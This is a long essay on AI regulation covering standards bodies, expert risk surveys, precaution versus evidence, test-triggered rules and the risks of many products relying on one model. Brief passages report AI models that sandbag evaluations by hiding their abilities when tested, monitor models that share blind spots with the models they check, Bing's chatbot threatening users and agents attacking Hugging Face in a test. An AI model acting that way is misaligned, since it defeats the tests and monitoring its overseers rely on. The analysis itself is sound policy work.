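Suppose a benefits office uses AI to flag suspicious claims. Of 100,000 claims, 1,000 are fraudulent. At one setting, the system catches 600 of these and wrongly flags 495 honest claims. At a stricter setting, it catches 900 but wrongly flags 4,950, which is about 15 more false alarms for each additional fraud caught.

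An engineer can calculate that figure, but no test can show whether the stricter setting is worth it, because that depends partly on what happens to the people the system flags. A false alarm does little harm if a clerk just takes a second look, but if the office stops the payments, a family may be unable to pay its rent. Claimants and welfare advisers probably know more about those consequences than people who test software.

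The European Ombudsman made a similar point when she opened the inquiry, writing that the AI standards would involve "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones. Galvagna (2023), in *Inclusive AI governance*, doubts that standards bodies have the expertise or the legitimacy to make such choices about fundamental rights.

Under the European Commission's checklist for reviewing standards, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices but should also avoid interpreting the law. JTC 21 cannot easily do both, because putting a number on the AI Act's "appropriate" accuracy would mean interpreting the law.

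Starr's division between measuring risks and accepting them offers a partial solution. Experts would describe the possible settings and their consequences, and an accountable public body would choose among them. The division is imperfect because deciding what to measure also involves values. Counting false alarms per claim, for instance, could hide that the system flags the same families every year.

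Legislators also can't set every number. Natalia Giorgi of the European Trade Union Confederation, who objects to letting private organisations make decisions about fundamental rights, told Corporate Europe Observatory that leaving technical details out of the law has advantages. But legislators could set the few limits that matter most to the people affected. For the benefits office, they could limit the number of false alarms for each fraud caught and require a person to review a claim before payments stop. JTC 21 could then specify how to count the false alarms and how large a sample to check.

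## What can regulators require when experts disagree?

When a standards committee publishes a standard, it reports that its members reached consensus. This may mean only that nobody kept objecting to the text, though a regulator might take it to mean that experts agree on how to make the product safe.

### Two kinds of consensus

ISO and the IEC define consensus as general agreement in which no important interested group sustains its opposition on a substantial issue. This rule is procedural and doesn't require members to be unanimous or to base their agreement on evidence. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025), by contrast, defines scientific consensus as general agreement among experts in a field, based on rigorous evidence that accumulates over time.

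A committee can reach procedural consensus while its members still disagree about the science. Suppose that half the members of a committee on hiring tools think tests on old job applications predict how well a tool will work, and the other half trust only trials with new applicants. They might all agree to require the provider to choose a suitable test and record its reasons, but a regulator still wouldn't know which test works. Opposition can also end because a small organisation can no longer afford to attend the meetings. The committee on machine learning in aircraft handled its disagreement more openly, by leaving the two most safety-critical levels out of its first edition.

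A scientific panel can report disagreement more easily than a standards body can, because a manufacturer has to know which requirement to meet. Bommasani describes how the IPCC, the UN's panel on climate science, seeks agreement through repeated discussion rather than voting. If its authors can't agree, they express the uncertainty in standard terms linked to probabilities, describe the competing interpretations and attach dissenting comments.

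Bommasani found no comparable process for AI policy and proposed that NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, create one. The conference depends heavily on funding from AI companies, which Bommasani considers a manageable risk.

### How far do experts agree about the risks?

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 types of AI risk for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions. The researchers invited 826 people from their own database or on a colleague's recommendation, and 163 completed the survey. The others volunteered through a public form or came through professional networks.

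The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times. After each round, they see how everyone answered, read the anonymous reasons and can change their own answers. This removes disagreements caused by people understanding a question differently. Anonymity should also reduce the pressure to agree with famous colleagues, although some people may move towards the middle just because they can see the group's answers. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. If the people who dropped out had more unusual views, the final answers would show more agreement than there was in the original group.

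Participants divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that each risk they knew about could cause over the next five years. Assuming governments and companies continue as they are, participants gave catastrophe an average probability of at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest average was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities, such as designing weapons or deceiving people. Assuming practical, cost-effective precautions, that average fell to 12%, and the average for every risk was still at least 5%.

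These averages can hide disagreement. An average of 10% could mean that everyone answered 10%, or that a fifth answered 50% and the rest answered zero. Saeri and colleagues report that participants disagreed sharply about how likely the worst outcomes were. Participants also disagreed about priorities. When everyone chose their three greatest concerns, the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 27% of the lists.

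Participants agreed more about responsibility. Saeri and colleagues counted a rating as consensus if more than 60% of participants chose the median on a five-point scale and at least 90% were within one point of it. For most risks, participants agreed by this strict test that developers of general-purpose models bear high or primary responsibility. They gave similarly high ratings to governments, regulators and standards bodies. But the survey did not cover which precautions would work, which is what a regulator most needs to know.

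Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, used a version of the method designed to map disagreement rather than reduce it. They surveyed 29 European policymakers, academics and other experts in two rounds in 2024. In the first round, eight of the 22 respondents (36%) expected AI to have transformative effects within two decades, and four (18%) expected extreme risks. These percentages are shares of a small group, so they aren't comparable with the probabilities in the larger survey. The group did agree that whether AI regulation stays useful will depend more on enforcement than on its scope or technical details.

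### What the probabilities can support

Saeri and colleagues warn that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and that specialists often give higher probabilities of extreme events than people with a good forecasting record. Their definition of catastrophe was also broad, including a financial loss of $100 billion as well as a million deaths. Participants in forecasting tournaments gave estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% for the probability of a much worse event, killing at least 800 million people, by 2030.

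Even the lowest of these figures, 0.01%, is high by the standards of safety engineering. Spread over ten years, it is 1 in 100,000 per year. That is a hundred times the limit that Buhl and colleagues used in their sketch of a safety case, and their limit was for events that kill 1,000 people.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, object to basing policy on estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they argue that nobody has a record of similar events, or a precise model, from which to calculate it. If they are right, a regulator can use surveys of experts to decide which dangers to investigate, but not to calculate how much a precaution is worth.

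### What the international reports agree on

In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reviewed the evidence for governments, drawing on more than 100 experts and an advisory panel with members nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. They found that AI's abilities were still improving quickly but unevenly, that criminals and state-linked groups were using AI in real cyberattacks, and that safety testing before release had become less reliable. They left open whether progress up to 2030 would slow down, continue or accelerate dramatically.

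The other group is a panel of 40 scientists set up by the UN General Assembly. Its *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about testing and added that the companies being evaluated design most of the tests themselves. The panel found no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow their instructions. It could not say how much AI increases the risk of a deliberate pandemic, or whether AI's effects on individual tasks will add up to faster economic growth. It counted more than 40 kinds of governance measure but found little evidence about how well they work. The panel's first full report is due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026).

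Neither group recommends specific policies. The UN panel describes its findings as a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. This resembles procedural consensus because the members agreed to publish a text, but they are scientists who were asked to assess evidence. The two reports aren't fully independent. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, chaired the first report and co-chairs the UN panel, which cites that report several times.

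Both groups describe an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may lock in rules that don't work, but if they wait for clear evidence, the harm may already have happened.

### How much evidence should a rule need?

Some policymakers and researchers want strong evidence before governments impose heavy burdens on developers. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects several examples. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent AI catastrophes. Members of Congress objected that there was little scientific evidence that advanced models could cause mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and called for an approach based on empirical evidence. Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued more narrowly that evidence of the risks should meet a high standard before governments adopt "highly committal" policies.

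Casper and colleagues reply that the answer depends on the type of rule. Substantive rules, such as a ban on releasing certain models, limit what developers can do with their systems. Process rules govern how developers work, for example by requiring them to test models and report incidents. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is substantive and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that ignorance can be a good reason to delay substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to introduce process rules sooner, because these produce the missing evidence.

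A simplified example shows when this works. Suppose a type of AI model might cause $10 billion of harm, and banning it would cost $1 billion in lost benefits. Requiring tests and reports would cost $20 million. If the model is dangerous, they would reveal this in time for a ban in 80% of cases. The table shows the expected cost of each policy:

| Chance that the model is dangerous | Do nothing | Require tests and reports | Ban it now |
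|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $10 million | $23 million | $1 billion |
| 5% | $500 million | $160 million | $1 billion |
| 20% | $2 billion | $580 million | $1 billion |
| 50% | $5 billion | $1.42 billion | $1 billion |

Tests and reports are cheapest for any probability between about 0.3% and 35%, so experts could disagree by a factor of 100 and still support the same rule. The case for a ban depends much more on whose estimate is right. But if tests and reports revealed the danger in time in only 10% of cases, they would be cheapest only between about 2% and 11%. The argument for process rules is therefore strongest for dangers that give some warning.

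Evidence may also never appear if nobody requires it. Casper and colleagues cite legal advice to companies not to write down dangers, because a claimant's lawyer could use the documents in court. They also point out that Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. A government that waits for companies to volunteer evidence may wait a long time and wrongly conclude that there is little to worry about.

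The line between the two types of rule is less clear in practice. A requirement to pass an outside assessment works like a ban if nobody knows how to do the assessment. Process rules can also be expensive, as Anthropic's work on its risk report showed. Casper and colleagues answer that leading companies have already promised to do much of what these rules would require. That answer is reasonable for the largest developers but less so for small ones.

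Another objection is that reports will lead to stricter rules. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded lawmakers, and that evidence-based policy should work this way. Process rules have attracted support from both sides. Newsom signed California's law on safety policies and incident reports a year after vetoing SB 1047, and Narayanan and Kapoor also favour transparency and incident reporting.

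### Is AI like tobacco or climate change?

Casper and colleagues compare some calls for more evidence to earlier campaigns by tobacco and fossil-fuel companies, which funded research that cast doubt on the harm from their products, then argued that the science was too uncertain to justify regulation. AI companies also fund and employ many of the researchers who study their products. Casper and colleagues complain that the article on evidence-based policy did not list the industry ties of five of its authors.

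An important weakness of the comparison with tobacco is that the worst harms people fear from AI have not happened, so someone can sincerely doubt them. By 1964, the US Surgeon General had concluded that smoking caused lung cancer, so tobacco companies that asked for more proof were disputing a harm that had already killed many people. Several heads of AI companies have also publicly warned about the worst dangers of AI, while tobacco executives did not warn the public about the dangers of smoking.

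Climate change is a closer match, because scientists predicted much of the damage before anyone could detect it. But they based those predictions on well-understood physics, and AI researchers have no comparable theory of how a more advanced model will behave.

Casper and colleagues also chose cases in which the people asking for delay turned out to be wrong. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor describe the opposite case. The US government restricted exports of encryption software because it feared that criminals would use it. Courts and later administrations removed most of the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. The history shows that companies can misuse a demand for evidence, but not that the demand is wrong. Regulators should therefore check who is making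 it and what evidence would satisfy them.

### Precaution

Some experts will probably still disagree after years of research. One response is the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone action against serious or irreversible harm. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law already obliges states to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. Their argument combines this principle with the right to life, which requires governments to protect people from some threats as well as to avoid killing them. They acknowledge that lawyers still debate exactly what the precautionary principle requires.

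A regulator that applied the precautionary principle could block a model's release until the developer showed that the model was safe. The regulator would first have to decide how plausible a threat must be to justify action, because acting on every danger that nobody could rule out could block almost any new technology. It would also have to consider the harm of blocking something useful, such as a medical AI that finds cancers doctors miss.

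If AI is less dangerous than the regulator fears, restrictions deprive the public of benefits and give the government powers it didn't need. Narayanan and Kapoor think these powers would tend to grow. Controls on nuclear weapons work partly because enriched uranium is hard to obtain, but AI has no equivalent. They estimate that freely downloadable models are only months behind the best ones. To keep dangerous abilities out of circulation for longer, a government would have to control who may publish or use a model. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that testing before release could still give defenders time to prepare.

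The case for precaution is strongest when it could be impossible to recover from the first failure. Casper and colleagues mention the space shuttle *Challenger*, which flew nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986. Nine successes in a row are consistent with a failure rate as high as 28%, so the record was very weak evidence that the shuttle was safe. Engineers could redesign the shuttle after the accident, but nobody could correct a mistake that caused human extinction.

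### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, which means making society better at withstanding and recovering from harm. They expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity did, because organisations need time to change how they work. They also expect companies to test a system in minor jobs before trusting it with important ones, so an AI that misunderstood instructions in dangerous ways would usually fail early.

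This approach gives regulators a lot to do, much of it outside AI companies. To reduce the risk of a biological attack, for example, a government could make suppliers of synthetic DNA check their orders, which would help whether or not the attacker used AI. To protect hospitals and power grids, it could pay security experts to find weaknesses before attackers do. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that for years automated tools have been better than people at finding some software flaws, and that defenders benefited from access to them. They concede that early internet attacks did serious damage before defences improved.

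Most of these measures would be useful even if Narayanan and Kapoor were wrong about AI, but others could backfire. For example, they want governments to encourage competition and openly published models, so that power over AI is less concentrated. They admit this could make a superintelligent AI harder to control and advise governments to be ready to change course, but a government can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

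Slow adoption did not protect Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents attacked it during a test. The writer Derek Thompson objects more generally that AI can develop abilities its makers did not expect, and thinks this may justify restricting what companies sell. Resilience also depends on many agencies spending money to prepare for disasters that may never happen, and Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the US government has done little of this so far.

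### Rules triggered by test results

Legislators could also agree in advance on what to do if a particular danger appears. For example, a rule might require developers to restrict access to any model that enables novices to complete certain steps in making a biological weapon. Both people who doubt that this will happen and people who worry that it will can support the rule, since the doubters expect it to impose little burden and the worried know it will apply if the danger appears.

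Several AI companies have adopted such rules, but the United Nations panel notes that the companies set their own thresholds and that nobody outside verifies the results. A regulator would need its own access to the models, an agreed test, and legal powers in place before anyone crossed the threshold. LawAI, a legal research organisation, likewise wants governments to build capacity now, while it is still unclear which dangers will prove real.

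The threshold must also leave enough time to respond. The UN panel cites a study in which the length of software tasks AI could complete doubled every four to seven months. Suppose hacking ability follows the same trend, and an agent becomes dangerous once it can do hacking tasks that take an expert 80 hours. To get a year's warning, a regulator would have to set the threshold at about 24 hours if ability doubles every seven months, but at 10 hours if it doubles every four. The lower threshold is safer, but it would restrict more models that never become dangerous.

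These rules work only if tests reveal a danger before it causes harm. If a model detects that it is being tested and performs below its ability, or if its abilities jump past the threshold between tests, the rules won't apply in time. A regulator could reduce this risk by testing during training as well as before release, and by limiting how far a developer may scale up a model between tests.

The rule must also specify what happens if the result is unclear. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. A rule that applied only after proof of danger would not have required those safeguards. People who want precaution and people who want strong evidence would still disagree about whether to require safeguards when results are unclear, but a dispute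 about one danger and one set of safeguards is easier to settle than a dispute about whether AI as a whole is dangerous.

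## What changes when the same AI is used everywhere?

Most safety limits, including the thresholds that AI companies set for their models, apply to one product at a time. A limit that is strict enough for a product with a few thousand users may be too weak for a model that hundreds of millions of people use, because even a small failure rate can then produce many failures, and one flaw can affect everyone at once.

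### Small rates and large totals

Suppose a chatbot gives a harmful answer once in every million uses. Someone who uses it ten times a day would get one about every 270 years. But if people use the chatbot a billion times a day, it would give 1,000 harmful answers a day.

If an AI system fails at rate p, the chance of at least one failure in n uses is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At a failure rate of one in a million, a product with 1,000 uses a day has about a 31% chance of giving at least one harmful answer in a year. With a billion uses a day, the chance is 99.9% in any ten minutes.

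The benefits of an AI system grow with use too, so a large total of harmful answers doesn't by itself justify a stricter limit. If a million useful answers are worth one harmful one, a billion are worth a thousand. But precautions with a fixed cost become worthwhile as use grows, as in the negligence test. Harm can also overwhelm the people who deal with it. Poison centres could handle a few extra calls a day, but perhaps not a thousand. To keep the total at 1,000 harmful answers a day while use grows tenfold, the developer would have to cut the failure rate from one in a million to one in 10 million.

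### One supplier or a hundred

Suppose 100 suppliers each serve 1% of users, and each has an independent 1% chance of a serious flaw this year. Compare them with a single supplier that serves everyone and has the same 1% chance:

| | 100 suppliers | One supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of users affected | 1% | 1% |
| Chance that nobody is affected | 37% | 99% |
| Chance that at least 10% of users are affected | Less than 1 in 10 million | 1% |
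| Chance that everyone is affected | 1 in 10²⁰⁰ | 1% |

If harm grows in proportion to the number of people affected, the expected harm is the same with one supplier as with several, but harm often grows faster than that. If 1% of hospitals lose a computer system, they can send patients to other hospitals, but they cannot do so if every hospital loses it. If doubling the share of users affected quadruples the harm, the expected harm from a single supplier is about 50 times as large. A single supplier might be able to afford better engineers, but even if they made a flaw ten times less likely, the expected harm would still be about five times as large.

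The 100 suppliers have this advantage only if the flaws in their products are independent. If they all build on one general-purpose model, a flaw in that model can affect all their customers, which would be a common-cause failure.

### Backups that fail together

Engineers have often overestimated how independent their backups were. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) describes a British Airways 747 that lost all four engines over the Indian Ocean in 1982. The industry had thought a four-engine failure so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of one as an instrument fault. All four engines failed because they had flown through the same cloud of volcanic ash, and they restarted when the aircraft descended out of it.

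On the Ariane 5 rocket's first flight, in 1996, the guidance computer and its identical backup shut down within a fraction of a second of each other because neither could handle the same large number. Similarly, a second copy of an AI model protects against a broken computer but not against an input that the model handles badly.

Using different programs should help more. Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1985), using 27 versions of a missile-defence program that students at two universities wrote separately from the same specification. Each version was very reliable over a million tests, but two or more failed on the same test much more often than if their failures had been independent.

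Unless programs fail independently, engineers can say little about how reliable a group of them is. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) considers three programs that run once a second and decide by majority vote. Each fails once in a million runs. The group has about a 1 in 100 million chance of failing in an hour if the failures are independent, but the chance could be as high as about 1 in 100 if they are not.

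*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the missile-defence experiment with AI agents as the programmers. The agents used 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of their programs passed the entrance tests. In a million further tests, two or more programs failed on the same test 429 times, while independent failures would have produced about 115 such cases. Many of the shared failures came from one geometrical mistake. The programs had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but many agents checked the circle that passes through all three points, which is not always the smallest one that contains them.

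Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. But more than half of the single-program average came from one very bad program, which the other two members of a group could usually outvote. Without that program, the average would have been about 173, so voting was much better at correcting one program's mistakes than at correcting the shared mistake.

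*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern across 224 programming problems. Voting among five AI-written programs raised average reliability from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the improvement possible if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from the same model, that share was below 30%.

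### Do different language models make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions with four possible answers, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more mistakes. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies, which suggests that the best models may protect less against each other's mistakes than weaker models do.

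*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) estimates how much independent information a panel of models provides. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of φ, the panel is equivalent to about k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) independent judges. Nine models from seven families had a correlation of 0.39 on the main dataset, so they provided as much information as about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise this above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. When all nine models agreed, they were right 91% of the time, compared with 99.99% for nine independent judges of the same accuracy.

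*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that, in a forecasting experiment, ten copies of one model were worth only about 1.4 independent forecasters.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, object that such measurements depend on what the researcher counts as independent. Two students who never meet will both fail the hardest exam questions. When Jo and colleagues allowed for each question's difficulty, the correlations between models shrank, and some became slightly negative. But they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, so they could not tell a hard question from a mistake that most models share. Kohli instead judged difficulty by how much 100 people disagreed about each answer, and found that difficulty explained only about 7% of the panel's shortfall on the main dataset.

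Different models may make the same mistakes because companies train them in similar ways, or because some questions are hard for every model. The risk is much the same either way, since the models still fail together, but the remedy depends on the cause. If the cause is similar training, more variety in training could help, but having more suppliers will achieve less when the questions are hard for every model.

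### Checking one model with another

AI companies increasingly use models to grade, monitor and correct other models. Suppose a model makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 answers, and a second model misses 1% of such mistakes. Then one in 100,000 answers will contain a dangerous mistake that gets through. But if the second model shares half of the first one's blind spots, about one in 2,000 will, which is 50 times as many. A developer who measured the 1% using mistakes that people had planted might not notice the difference.

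AI models used as judges also favour models that resemble them. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had one of Alibaba's Qwen models mark the answers of a smaller Qwen model and a Llama model from Meta. The judge marked 71% of the smaller Qwen model's answers and 67% of the Llama model's as correct. But on a multiple-choice version of the test with known answers, the Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. All nine judges showed the same bias, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy.

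Checking against outside evidence avoids part of this problem. *JuryProbe* (2026) describes a system that estimates when a panel of models is likely to approve a false claim together, and sends those approvals to be checked against sources. For the same reason, a program that compares a dose with a prescription is a better safeguard than a second language model.

Removing a hazard is often better than adding a backup to guard against it. In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Leveson, Dulac and colleagues rank backups among the least effective and most expensive ways to make a system safe. They add that backups can encourage people to take risks, as when managers launched the space shuttle *Challenger* in cold weather partly because they trusted a second seal. A company worried that an AI agent will make bad payments could pay for a second model to monitor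 it, but denying the agent access to the bank account would be cheaper and safer.

### The CrowdStrike outage

A failure on 19 July 2024 showed how quickly one supplier can disrupt a society. CrowdStrike, which sells security software that runs deep inside Windows, sent its customers a small file with new instructions for spotting attacks. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the file made the software look for a 21st value when only 20 were available, which crashed the computer. Several earlier files of the same type had worked, and the company's tests missed the mismatch because they accepted anything in the 21st position, so the software never had to read it.

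The CrowdStrike outage crashed about 8.5 million computers, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). That was less than 1% of Windows machines, but CrowdStrike's customers ran many critical services. TechTarget's *BitLocker workaround may offer aid for CrowdStrike customers* reports that the outage halted airline services and disrupted healthcare organisations and government agencies. A regulator that looked only at market share would have underestimated how much depended on this software.

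Certification did not prevent the outage either. CrowdStrike put each new Windows version of its main software through Microsoft's certification tests, but those tests used the instruction files that existed at the time, and CrowdStrike released the faulty file later. AI companies can similarly change a model's instructions or filters after an assessor has examined it, without releasing a new model.

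AI services have begun having outages. Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) reports an analysis of American users' complaints about ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot. The number of days on which one of these services received more than ten times its usual number of complaints rose from six in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51. The usual number was the median for the whole period, so a service that gained many users would have more such days even if it had not become less reliable.

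On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had problems at the same time. Cornelißen's *Drei Stunden ohne ChatGPT, Claude und Grok* (2026) reports that Anthropic took almost three hours to resolve its incident and that programmers could not simply switch to one of the other services. None of the companies published a cause. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* leaves open whether the failures were a coincidence or came from something the services share. A third possibility is that people who left one service overloaded the next.

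### Harms that product rules don't cover

Under product law, each manufacturer assesses its own product. If 5,000 products contain the same model, 5,000 manufacturers can each conclude that their risk is small, and nobody has to add the risks together. The EU's extra duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk partly fill this gap, but they apply automatically only to models trained with very large amounts of computing power. A smaller model used in thousands of products is not covered unless the Commission designates it because of its reach.

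Some harms build up even when no single product is defective. A city's air can be unhealthy even if every car meets its exhaust limit, so governments also limit pollution in the air itself. AI in hiring may need something similar. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers that each picked a language model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the employers had chosen applicants at random, only 0.3% would have gotten none.

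Some of those 20% were rightly rejected, because good recruiters would also tend to reject the same weak candidates. Researchers disagree about the overall effect. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises work by Kleinberg and Raghavan showing that a shared scoring rule can suit each employer and still make society worse off. Peng and Garg, however, argue that shared tools can help applicants on average, since those who do well get several offers and can choose among them. Either way, an audit of one employer's tool could not detect that every employer was rejecting the same people.

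Other harms come from systems that react to each other. Jo and colleagues mention that firms with similar pricing software may keep prices high without agreeing to. On 6 May 2010, automated trading programs helped to push American share prices down by more than 5% in a few minutes, before most of the loss reversed. Regulators responded by pausing trading in any share whose price moved too far too fast, which works whichever program caused the movement. Air traffic control uses a similar principle. Leveson and colleagues attribute much of its safety to separate sectors and wide gaps between aircraft, which leave time to correct a mistake before it spreads. AI agents that trade or negotiate with each other could have limits on speed and spending for the same reason.

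### Recalling something that society depends on

A regulator can recall a toaster without much disruption, but withdrawing a widely used AI model could do more harm than leaving it in use until its flaw is fixed. Suppose the flaw causes $1 million of harm a day and the developer needs 30 days to fix it. If sudden withdrawal would cost hospitals, banks and other customers $10 million a day for the ten days they need to switch, the regulator would cause $100 million of harm to prevent $30 million. The developer can do the same calculation, so the threat of a recall gives it less reason to be careful.

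The regulator would do better with narrower powers. It could order the developer to go back to an earlier version, or to block one dangerous use and leave the rest running, much as California barred Waymo from freeways. It could also require essential services to keep a fallback that doesn't depend on the same model, and to practise using it. If hospitals could switch in one day, withdrawal would cost $10 million and the threat of it would be credible again.

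The authorities also need enough staff to find the flaw. If checking one product takes a specialist two weeks, checking 5,000 would take that specialist about 200 years. The small size of the EU's evaluation unit and New York City's weak enforcement of its hiring law suggest that authorities cannot check most AI products individually. They could work more efficiently by examining the shared model thoroughly once and then sampling the products built on it, as long as they can identify those products.

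### How wide use can make AI safer

When many people use the same system, its failures are discovered sooner. If a kind of failure happens once in a million uses, a product used 1,000 times a day would take almost three years, on average, to produce one. A model used a billion times a day would produce 1,000 on the first day. Even if users reported only 1% of them, the developer would have ten cases to study. The aviation industry also learns from failures in service, but much more slowly. The advantage is smaller for harms that users don't notice.

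A developer that runs its model on its own computers can also fix a flaw in every copy at once. If 100 suppliers had separate models, each would have to find and fix its own model's flaws, and some would do it badly.

An update can fix a fault only if the fault leaves the update system working. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty file after 78 minutes, but this did not help computers that could no longer start. TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage* explains that there was no automatic fix and that staff had to restart some machines in a special mode. Ten days after the crash, the number of computers online was about 99% of the usual number. Models that people have downloaded are even harder to correct. The update system can also spread a new fault to every user.

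### Remedies from finance and infrastructure

Staged updates are the simplest protection against a bad release. The supplier sends an update to a small group, watches for problems and then sends it to larger groups. CrowdStrike adopted this method for its instruction files after the outage and gave customers more control over when to install them. If it had started with 0.1% of the affected machines, about 8,500 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. If a model is used a billion times a day, a failure that occurs once in a million uses would appear about ten times in a one-day trial on 1% of traffic.

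Regulators could require staged updates without imposing much of a burden, but they would need an exception for urgent security repairs, because delaying them would leave most users exposed. A short trial also won't reveal harm that takes months to appear, or faults in situations the trial group rarely encounters.

Financial regulators have gone further and imposed duties on suppliers because of who depends on them. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, European authorities can designate a technology supplier as critical to the financial system. They consider how much disruption its failure would cause, how many important institutions rely on it and how easily those institutions could replace it. The authorities can demand information from designated suppliers, inspect them and recommend changes. The first list, in November 2025, named 19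 suppliers. It included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but no company whose main business is developing AI models. Banks must also have plans for leaving suppliers that support their important functions.

This approach suits AI because it doesn't depend on a system's intended use. Governments could extend it to any model that hospitals, power companies or public offices would struggle to replace, and require the developer to warn customers about changes, keep old versions available and practise recovering from failures. The main weakness is enforcement. If a supplier ignores a recommendation, the authorities' last resort is to make banks stop using that supplier, which is hard when the supplier is critical. Fines would be easier to use.

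Diversity rules would require essential services to use more than one supplier, or limit how many could rely on the same one. They should work fairly well against outages and bad updates, provided the suppliers don't share a data centre or an upstream model. They would help less with mistakes that different models have in common, and could even increase the total number of mistakes. If one model makes mistakes in 1% of cases and its rival in 3%, splitting the work equally between them produces twice as many mistakes as using the better model alone. Requiring services to keep the rival as a tested backup instead would avoid most of the extra mistakes.

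Shared incident reporting would help authorities notice when incidents in different products have the same cause. Suppose a flaw in a model causes one error a year in each of 5,000 products. Each manufacturer sees one unexplained complaint and has little reason to investigate, but anyone who collected all 5,000 reports would see a pattern. The AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents to the authority of the country where they happened, so the reports on one model could be spread across 27 countries. To connect them, authorities would need a shared database that records the model and version involved in each incident. Many manufacturers could supply these details only if the model's developer told them whenever it changed the version.
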